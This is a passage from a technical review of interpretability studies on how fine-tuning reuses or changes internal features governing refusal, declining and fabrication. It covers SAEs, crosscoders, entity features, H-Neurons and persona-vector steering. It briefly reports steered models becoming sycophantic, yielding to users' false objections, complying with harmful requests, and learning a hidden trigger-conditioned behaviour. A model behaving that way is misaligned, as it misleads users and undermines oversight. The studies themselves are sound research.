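Only five features appeared in both sets. All of them came from an SAE trained on the pretrained model. As reweighting predicts, the directions that controlled refusal were therefore available before fine-tuning, but harmful requests did not activate them in the same way.

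A cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Some of that may be new, but much of it is probably due to the limit of 64 features. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary Gemma SAE reconstructed a refusal direction with a similarity of 0.86. Training the SAE further on conversations raised the similarity to 0.98.

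Refusing to help build a bomb is different from admitting ignorance about Harle, but both require the model to decline where it would otherwise have answered. The refusal study makes it plausible that fine-tuning can produce this behavior from existing features.

### Reasoning

Models trained to reason often backtrack: they abandon one line of thought and try another, typically after a word such as "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced this behavior in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for reasoning. They ran the original model and the reasoning model on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, then subtracted the average activation over the full texts.

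The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the original model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding the reasoning model's own. Neither direction made the original model backtrack. Random noise also affected the reasoning model, but much less.

Fine-tuning changed how the later layers respond to the direction and did not need to create it at this layer. In the later layers, this would presumably appear as a change in the strength of other features. A study of only one layer could miss this kind of reuse.

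The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was present in many contexts where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues studied a single reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof.

Other studies of reasoning suggest that reuse can be selective and can have drawbacks. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of SAE features in a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, training on written-out reasoning repurposed shared features but also suppressed features specific to the original model, and general performance fell severely. Suppressing a feature could make a model worse at recalling facts, even though it involves no new concept.

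*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that fine-tuning causes a broader change. It models reasoning as a sequence of switches between internal states and finds that fine-tuning reorganizes this sequence in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. This finding is compatible with reweighting, because the same features could become active in a different order.

### LoRA as a steering vector

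If fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing concepts, steering might sometimes be able to replace it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) reports several such cases in Gemma 3 12B. The tasks required the model to draw a conclusion that no training example states. In one, the model learned to choose the risky option in various scenarios and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to name the city.

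Wang and colleagues trained LoRA matrices of rank 64 on a single layer. Such matrices can add very different vectors to the activations for different texts. The researchers collected the vectors that LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along one line, with absolute cosine similarities close to 1, so LoRA had in effect learned to add some amount of a single direction, whatever the text was about.

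They also trained a single steering vector from scratch instead of using LoRA. It did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks. In another task, the model had to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present, and then report that it had such a trigger. Both methods taught the model the conditional behavior, but it did badly at reporting the trigger with either method.

However, a single direction need not be a concept the model already has. For the model trained to act safely, the evidence for an existing concept is fairly good, because the words most closely associated with the direction included "cautious" and "lowering". The directions for the other tasks had no such clear meaning. For one function, five training runs produced vectors that were not very similar to one another, which is hard to explain if each run found the model's existing direction for that function.

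The city task is a real counterpart to the example of Harle and Whitby. The researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, which made the model treat "City 12345" as Tokyo, for example. The model already had a concept of Tokyo, but before training it had no information about which city the code name stood for. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a fact by doing little more than shifting the model's activations in one direction. Adding the same vector on every text could not store thousands of separate facts, so if LoRA training against fabrication turned out to work this way, it would more likely be changing a general tendency, such as caution.

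Prasanth K (2026), an independent researcher, came to the opposite conclusion about LoRA in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, after training Gemma 2 9B on instructions from Alpaca and applying an SAE for the original model to the difference $h' - h$. The SAE's error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the difference, which is worse than predicting no difference. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

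The test is biased against reweighting. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it can't represent a feature that LoRA weakened. The SAE also adds its constants $b_{\text{dec}}$, which suit whole activations but not differences between them. Pure reweighting could therefore produce large errors too.

Prasanth K also compared the directions in the new SAEs with those in the original one. The best match for each new feature had an average cosine similarity of about 0.07, which is about what the best of 16,384 random matches would average in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The paper instead compares this figure with zero, the approximate expected similarity between two random directions. Most of the new features thus look as unrelated to the old ones as random vectors would. They may have barely moved from their random starting values during training, in which case they provide little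 evidence about what LoRA added.

### Features that seem new

A crosscoder looks for new features more directly, by learning one list of features for two models at once. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024. For the same text $x$, it reconstructs the activations of both models as

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

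Here "base" is the pretrained model. Feature $j$ has the same strength $f_j(x)$ in both models but a separate direction in each. If the base direction $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to zero during training, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, and researchers label it "chat-only".

Early crosscoders produced thousands of chat-only features, many of them with no clear meaning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these labels were wrong. The cause was the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For each feature, it is proportional to

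$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\right).$$

If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero can reduce the crosscoder's penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept then looks new. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only one. The penalty for the two halves is $f_j\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + f_j\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2$, the same as for one shared feature, so it doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

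Their remedy, Latent Scaling, asks how much of a supposedly new feature is present in each model. For model $m$ and a set of texts $x_i$, they find the multiple of the feature that best fits a target $y_i^m$:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\,f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i^m \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a higher ratio means that the base model contains it too. The researchers calculate the ratio once with the crosscoder's reconstruction errors as the target, to find concepts whose base direction has wrongly shrunk to zero, and once with the reconstructions themselves as the target, to find concepts that the crosscoder has split in two.

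In Gemma 2 2B, the original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed these checks. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models*, a post about this work, explains that most were present in both models at different intensities. Fine-tuning had reweighted these existing features.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that drops the penalty and instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features passed the checks, and many were easy to interpret. Several responded to different kinds of harmful request. Two became active when a user stated something false, and another when a request lacked necessary information.

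Another feature seemed to mark the limits of the model's knowledge. It was active for questions about how the Giants had played the day before and the current price of gold, but not for "Who are the Giants?" or a question about what determines the gold price. In the older crosscoder, a similar feature that also passed the checks responded to a question about an invented dinosaur.

Of the features in this work, these are the most closely related to fabrication, but nobody tested whether they reduce it. The false-information features respond to the user's errors, and detecting the model's own errors is a different task. The knowledge feature concerns information the model can't access, such as yesterday's scores, so it may not help much with an obscure fact from the nineteenth century.

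Chat-only features don't have to be new concepts either. A crosscoder gives each feature the same strength in both models, so it needs a separate chat-only feature when an existing direction becomes active in a new context only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge they can't distinguish such shifts from concepts learned in fine-tuning. The false-information features might be old directions that conversations now activate.

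Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models, because training favors shared features, each of which helps reconstruct both models. The researchers' post reports that a crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap between the two models' predictions, but its reconstruction error closed just as much. An SAE trained directly on the differences in activations closed 88%. When the researchers applied Latent Scaling to an SAE for the original model, the chat-specific features they found were not interpretable. This result is in some tension with the refusal study, which used the same model, although the post suggests several possible technical reasons for it, including too small an SAE.

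Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to correct the bias by reserving some features for each model. They mainly compared models from different developers, but they also compared a steering direction for "hallucinating" in Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features. The best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.26. If fabrication depends on existing features, it may depend on a combination of many rather than a single feature that training could turn down. The check did not measure how often the model fabricated.

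The training method may also affect the result. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six preference-training methods to three small instruction-tuned models. Two largely preserved the original features, while direct preference optimization (DPO) rotated shared features and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) weakened them. The effects differed between model families, and ORPO reduced Llama's score for general answer quality from 6.33 to 2.12. The study's SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, compared with 2 billion for those in *Feature Drift*, so its detailed claims about features need confirmation.

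In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell reports exploratory experiments from a single-author newsletter. After LoRA training on the writings of Marcus Aurelius, 15 of 286 active features (5.2%) were active only in the fine-tuned model. After training on advertising copy in 12 styles, 81 of 664 (12.2%) were, though the sparse autoencoder for that experiment had 12,000 features and only 2,400 training examples. Thirteen of the 15 features from the first experiment had almost no effect when changed individually, and Blackwell attributes most of the adaptation to shared features at new strengths. A follow-up, *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, describes training on Alpaca as reweighting existing features and training on Stoic philosophy as building new ones. In a comparison of only four sets of training texts on a 70-billion-parameter model, Alpaca changed the internal features least and the outputs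 most. The percentages from the first two experiments suggest that the share of new features depends on how unfamiliar the training material is.

### How far to trust the features

Fine-tuning can appear to change a model much more when measured by SAE features than by raw activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) started with a Gemma 3 1B model that had already learned to follow instructions and fine-tuned it further, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use. Raw activations before and after this additional training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The similarity between SAE feature strengths fell much further, to 0.557 in a late layer after training on logical inference.

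A similarity of 0.96 still allows a sizable change, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 28% of their length. The SAEs also set any strength below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off. Most importantly, reweighting would itself produce a large shift in feature strengths. Chopra's comparison doesn't show whether the old SAE still reconstructed the new activations well, so it can't distinguish reweighting from new directions.

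Even a good reconstruction score can mislead. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction can account for most of the variation in a model's activations. If its share is $w_1$ and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the remaining variation}}{\text{unexplained share of all variation}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

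With $w_1 = 0.9$, an SAE that misses 5% of the total variation would miss about 50% of the variation outside that one direction. This could affect the transfer results in *Feature Drift*. Galichin and colleagues excluded the special tokens at the start and end of texts, which often have extreme activations, so the distortion may be smaller in their case.

Another difficulty is that SAEs with almost arbitrary features can score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. When these SAEs' reconstructions replaced a model's activations, the model predicted text about as well as with fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better. So an SAE that transfers well to a chat model has not necessarily found the concepts that the two models share.

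The features can also change from one training run of the SAE to the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 failed to recur when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. A small penalty on feature strengths raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, so the problem may lie largely in how people train SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carried most of the useful information, and that the unstable ones tended to fall within the same small region of activation space each time. Different runs seem to divide that region into features differently, so the region is safer to study than any one feature in it.

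Steering experiments are less vulnerable to these problems. Ward and colleagues computed their backtracking direction without an SAE, and Galichin and colleagues checked that their combination of features changed what the model refused. For fabrication, comparable evidence would be a direction from the original model that makes the fine-tuned model state fewer falsehoods without making it answer fewer questions.

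## Internal signals that govern answering, declining and inventing

Research on how models respond to names comes closest to identifying such a direction. A pretrained model already has features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning seems to make these features influence whether the model answers or declines.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. This method is coarser than SliCK because it classifies whole entities rather than single facts.

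The researchers then applied SAEs to the activations at the last token of each name. For feature $k$ and one type of entity $t$, they calculated

$$s_{k,t} = (\text{share of unknown entities on which } k \text{ is active}) - (\text{share of known entities on which } k \text{ is active}).$$

Each feature's rank depended on the lowest of its four scores, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-weight model, one feature was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and another was active for the real names. Features for unknown entities were also more active on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, which makes it less likely that they respond only to odd spellings.

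Pretrained Gemma has no habit of declining, but its developers trained the chat version to decline when it lacks information. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the 2-billion-weight chat model. When they added the direction of the unknown-entity feature to its activations, it declined almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often. They also edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, replacing it with

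$$W' = W - v v^{\top} W,$$

where $v$ is the unknown-entity direction, scaled to length 1. After this change no part of the model can write along $v$, and the model declined much less often.

Although the SAE came from the pretrained model, its features changed a behavior that only fine-tuning had encouraged. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reuse an existing signal to prevent some fabrications. But the steering was strong, about twice the length of the activation vectors, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, so the increase in declining did not mean the model was better at selecting which questions to decline.

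The same features may affect recall. In Gemma, some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Dang and colleagues saw a similar loss of attention to names after training on unknown facts. Strengthening the unknown-entity signal to prevent fabrication might therefore also make some stored facts harder to recall.

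### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a stand-in with 30 million features for the model's MLP layers and identified which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. Because the stand-in is approximate, they checked the results by changing feature strengths in the real model.

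Claude has a group of "can't answer" features that promote an apology. Other features, which are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, switch these on, so the model declines by default. Features for unknown names also promote declining. To answer, the model has to suppress this default.

A famous name easily suppresses the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball". When they weakened the "known answer" features, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead.

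The invented name Michael Batkin did not activate the "known answer" features, so Claude declined to answer by default, saying that it could find no record of such a person. When the researchers switched those features on, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. It also invented an answer, pickleball, without this intervention when they removed the conversation format and had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of".

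When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. They responded to Karpathy's familiar name even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. It also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, whose name it did not recognize.

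An obscure person like Harle could fall into either group. The model declines if the name is unfamiliar, but it may invent a place of death if the name appeared just often enough in pretraining to seem familiar. This fits Fan and colleagues' explanation of fabrications about obscure real items.

A simple formula helps to show what fine-tuning could change. Let $b$ be the default push towards declining, $k(q)$ the strength of the "known answer" signal on question $q$, and $w$ how strongly that signal suppresses the default. The model declines when

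$$b - w\,k(q) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad k(q) < \frac{b}{w}.$$

Raising $b$ or lowering $w$ makes the model decline more questions. That might prevent the error about Karpathy, but it would also block correct answers about people whose names produce an equally weak signal. To prevent the error without losing those answers, fine-tuning would have to make $k(q)$ depend on whether the model can recall the requested fact, not just on whether the name is familiar.

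The real mechanism is more complicated. Switching on the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required very strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe the published cases as selected successes.

*Entity-recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated part of the test on a pretrained model. Gemma completed the sentence about Batkin with "golf", at a probability of 12.1%, instead of declining by default. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes declining the default, although Gemma and Claude differ in many other ways.

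The post's next experiment switched on 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. At five times the strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. Many of these features probably represent Jordan himself, so the experiment may have given Batkin some of Jordan's attributes without changing a general sense of familiarity. Removing the features from the prompt about Jordan lowered the probability of "basketball" about as much as removing 4,697 random features did.

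### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

Researchers often judge a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen known entity scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The measure of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* is likewise the share of pairs put in the right order. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC needs no cutoff, so it does not depend on how readily a model declines.

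Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), looked for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model than those in the original study. The best single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.814 (95% CI 0.731–0.898). An ordinary probe scored 0.887 (95% CI 0.823–0.941), and an even simpler probe, based on the difference between two averages, scored 0.859. The known-unknown signal therefore also exists in a larger, newer model. The SAE feature is easier to interpret than a probe but predicts no better.

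Steering with that feature did not improve the model's choices about when to decline. Switching off 200 features at once, 0.3% of the SAE's total, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of switching off random sets of the same size. It made fabrication worse, although the effect had looked like an improvement before another model graded the answers. On known entities, false answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to zero.

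The result calls for caution because the model answered only 8% of questions about supposedly known entities correctly before steering, which leaves little room to test whether steering preserves good answers. Still, the experiment shows that comparing steering with random features isn't enough, because a change can be far larger than chance would produce and still be harmful.

Prediction and control can come apart because they depend on different properties of a direction. A probe needs a direction along which known and unknown entities differ. Steering needs one to which later layers respond. If $z$ is the model's score for declining and steering adds a small amount $\alpha$ of a direction $p$, then

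$$\Delta z \approx \alpha\,(\nabla_h z)^{\top} p,$$

where $\nabla_h z$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. A highly accurate probe may still have almost no overlap with this gradient. Its direction could reflect a by-product of recognizing a name that later layers ignore.

A more accurate probe can give a less useful direction for steering. Suppose that activations for true and false answers are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ but means that differ by $\delta$. The best linear probe then points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ rather than $\delta$. It gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, even if the model uses those directions.

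*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared two steering directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along the difference between averages raised or lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test, depending on the sign. Steering along the weights of a trained probe kept the score between 32.5% and 33.0%, with no steady trend. The test used one model and one dataset.

The effect of steering is also limited by what the model has stored. *HACK* (2025) separates fabrications in which the model has the relevant knowledge from those in which it does not. Steering produced correct answers in the first group but did not help in the second. This is expected, because success meant giving the right answer. When the model lacks the knowledge, success would have to mean declining to answer.

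Other results are more encouraging. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report in *Where Confabulation Lives* that steering with directions linked to inventing facts about unknown entities changes this behavior with little disruption. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a chat version of Gemma that relates more directly to the answer than to the name. On questions the model did not decline, this feature separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732 before the model began to reply. Such a signal might help with the Karpathy case, where the name is familiar but the answer is missing. Even if steering with it failed, it could be used, for example, to warn users or to provide a reward in training.

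### Neurons associated with hallucination

Some researchers have looked for the same kind of signal in individual neurons, the units inside a model's MLP layers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For each neuron $j$ at token $t$, they measured the relative size of its contribution to the layer's output:

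$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert_2}{\lVert h_t \rVert_2}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the output of the whole MLP layer and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. Gao and colleagues averaged this ratio over the words that stated the answer, then trained a probe with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 had a positive weight, and the researchers named these H-Neurons.

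In six models, probes based on H-Neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for probes based on equal numbers of random neurons. The H-Neuron probes also worked on medical questions and invented entities, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on invented entities was 43.1%, worse than guessing.

H-Neurons seem to originate in pretraining. Gao and colleagues trained the probes on chat models and applied them unchanged to the pretrained versions, where they still performed better than chance for all six models. Fine-tuning also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. This supports the idea that fine-tuned models inherit much of the mechanism behind fabrication from pretraining, though a neuron with unchanged weights can still behave differently if its inputs change.

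Amplifying H-Neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's incorrect objections and comply with harmful requests. Suppressing them generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. They also say that simple suppression is not enough to control fabrication well. These tests did not measure whether models stated fewer falsehoods on ordinary factual questions.

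Two later studies tested this more directly. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes in six domains on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 in a different one. This drop may exaggerate how much fabrication differs between factual subjects, because the domains included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding flaws in code, where a wrong answer is not a failure to recall a fact. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the error rate by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This steering result doesn't depend on transfer between domains, since the neurons were tested in their own domain.

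Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that such neurons predict false answers in Gemma 3 4B. But suppressing them lowered the model's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which suggests that more than half of this small drop came from general disruption. The judge counted refusals as incorrect, so the result does not show whether the model fabricated more or declined more.

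Across three datasets, 19 of 22 H-Neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons that the method had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one somewhat arbitrarily. Suppressing that neuron could then have little effect because the others remain active.

### Steering while the model trains

A persona vector is a direction for a general trait, such as flattery or a tendency to fabricate. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* in 2025. To extract a vector for fabrication, researchers give a model the same questions under two sets of instructions. One set encourages it to make things up, while the other asks only for a helpful answer. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the procedure, a judge filters the responses, and the researchers average the activations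 over all the tokens in each response. With $P$ as the set of responses that fabricate and $N$ as the set of those that do not, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{r \in P}\bar h^{\ell}(r) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{r \in N}\bar h^{\ell}(r),$$

where $\bar h^{\ell}(r)$ is the average activation for response $r$. According to Lambert, researchers then choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

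The vector contrasts two ways of responding rather than known and unknown names, so it may combine several things, such as confidence, detail and willingness to comply with an instruction to invent. Its origins are also less clear than those of Ferrando's features, because researchers usually extract it from a chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which uses evil and sycophancy as examples, reports that persona vectors change most early in pretraining and continue to develop throughout it. A fabrication vector may develop in the same way.

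Fine-tuning can move a model along this direction. If $\bar h$ and $\bar h'$ are average activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, the movement is

$$m = \frac{(\bar h' - \bar h)^{\top} v}{\lVert v \rVert_2}.$$

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original research showed that persona vectors, including the one for hallucination, predict and control changes in a model's traits during fine-tuning. Movement along the hallucination vector measures an average tendency, so a developer cannot use it to tell which answers will be false, or whether a lower hallucination rate comes from better recall or from declining to answer more often.

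Steering during training uses the vector to prevent the movement. Suppose that the training data would normally push the model a distance $s$ along a unit vector $v$. If researchers add $c\,v$ to the activations throughout training, the weights need to supply only the remainder:

$$\Delta h \approx (s - c)\,v.$$

The researchers remove the added vector when training ends. In this simplified picture, setting $c$ equal to $s$ leaves the model unchanged along that direction, but it can still learn other things from the data.

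Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested the method on teaching a model new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different conversations. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but made the model more prone to fabricate. When they steered at all layers during training, the model's hallucination score was about 20 out of 100, the same as before fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the new facts was 79%. Steering only after training gave the same hallucination score but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%.

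New-fact accuracy was therefore 14 percentage points lower. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed roughly the same. This is weak evidence that ordinary recall was unaffected, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions while declining open ones that it could have answered. The hallucination score came from just 20 questions, with ten answers to each, graded by another model.

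An independent test found a much smaller benefit. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data designed to make them hallucinate, with the vector added at one layer. Even at the highest strength, their scores for expressing the trait were still 94.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, 77.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. The stronger training data and the single layer may explain much of the difference from the earlier result. Training may also have produced the same behavior through other directions, which the simple formula leaves out.

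Steering had a larger effect on harmful requests. On one safety test, the share that succeeded fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama and from 72.3% to 4.4% for the smaller Qwen model. Much of this drop may have undone an effect of the training data, which had made the models more willing to comply. The result fits Gao and colleagues' view that fabrication and compliance share some mechanisms. A developer who steers a model only to reduce false answers could therefore also change which requests it refuses for other reasons. Each condition was a single training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

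Chen and Arditi also steered the model while training it on its own answers, which gave it no new facts and would not normally change its behavior. In the formula above, $s$ is then close to zero, and training should adjust the weights to offset the added vector. Removing the vector should then shift the model by about $-c\,v$, away from fabrication. Its hallucination score did fall from the original level to nearly zero, and its MMLU score barely changed. This is unusually direct evidence that fine-tuning without new facts can make a model less inclined to fabricate. But Chen and Arditi did not report how often the model declined to answer or how many open factual questions it still answered correctly, so the improvement could be largely due to the model answering more selectively.

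## Training only on what the model already knows

A simpler approach than steering during training is to limit the training answers to facts the model could already state. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on known facts alone did almost no harm, but they used bare questions with one-fact answers. In ordinary instruction data, one answer may contain 20 claims, of which the model knows 15. A developer then has to find the other five and decide what to do with them.

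Studies of this approach usually compare it with ordinary SFT, which can increase fabrication. A method can therefore look good just by avoiding that increase. To show that a model fabricates less than it did before fine-tuning, a study has to compare it with its pretrained base model.

### How unfamiliar examples shape errors

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explained why the answers to unfamiliar training questions matter. If a model has no trace of the right answer, it can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. Suppose there are $n$ unfamiliar examples, $n_y$ of which have the answer $y$. The best single guess for all of them minimizes

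$$-\sum_y n_y \log P(y), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P(y) = \frac{n_y}{n}.$$

Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would answer any unfamiliar new question with a guess that matches the mix of answers in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly from A to D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar examples were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. They also found support for the hypothesis in Mistral 7B.

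A second experiment fine-tuned three models on trivia questions, each with a different set of answers. The first model's set gave the true answer to every question. The second's gave "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, and the third's gave it for an equal number of questions chosen at random. As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second declined more often, while the third model's behavior did not depend on familiarity. The effect therefore depends on which questions get "I don't know" as their answer, not on how many. The experiment had no untuned model for comparison, so it shows how to change a tuned model's errors but not whether the tuned model fabricates less than its base model.

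How well the model knows a fact also matters. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that fine-tuning on true but lesser-known facts led to 5–10% lower accuracy than fine-tuning on better-known ones, even though the model had seen all the facts in pretraining. Training on only the better-known facts did at least as well as training on the whole set. Both results again compare fine-tuned models with each other.

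Relabelling works for short answers, but Kang and colleagues point out that for a long answer, someone has to remove only the details unfamiliar to the model. This is expensive to do by hand, and later methods automate it.

### Answers the model writes itself

One way to keep training answers within a model's knowledge is to let the model write them. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that does this in its supervised stage. For prompts that call for facts, the base model sees five similar prompts with human answers and then answers the new prompt itself. Other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers.

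Lin and colleagues also scored the base model, which is unusual in this literature. The table shows their results for biographies written by Llama 2 70B, measured as the average share of claims that are true.

| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
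| SFT on the model's own answers | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5 |
| SFT on own answers for factual prompts, human answers for others | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |

The last version scores 4.8 points higher than ordinary SFT but 3.6 points lower than the base model. The method avoided more than half of the loss that ordinary SFT would have caused, but the model still fabricated more than it did before tuning. The comparison with the base model isn't perfectly even, because the base model had example biographies to imitate, which may have kept its answers short. The tuned models did state more true facts.

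A smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B produced the same ranking. The base model scored 39.1, and it scored 37.9 after training on its own biographies. Biographies written with the help of retrieved documents were more accurate, scoring 55.4, but training on them lowered the model's score further, to 35.7, presumably because they contained facts it didn't know.

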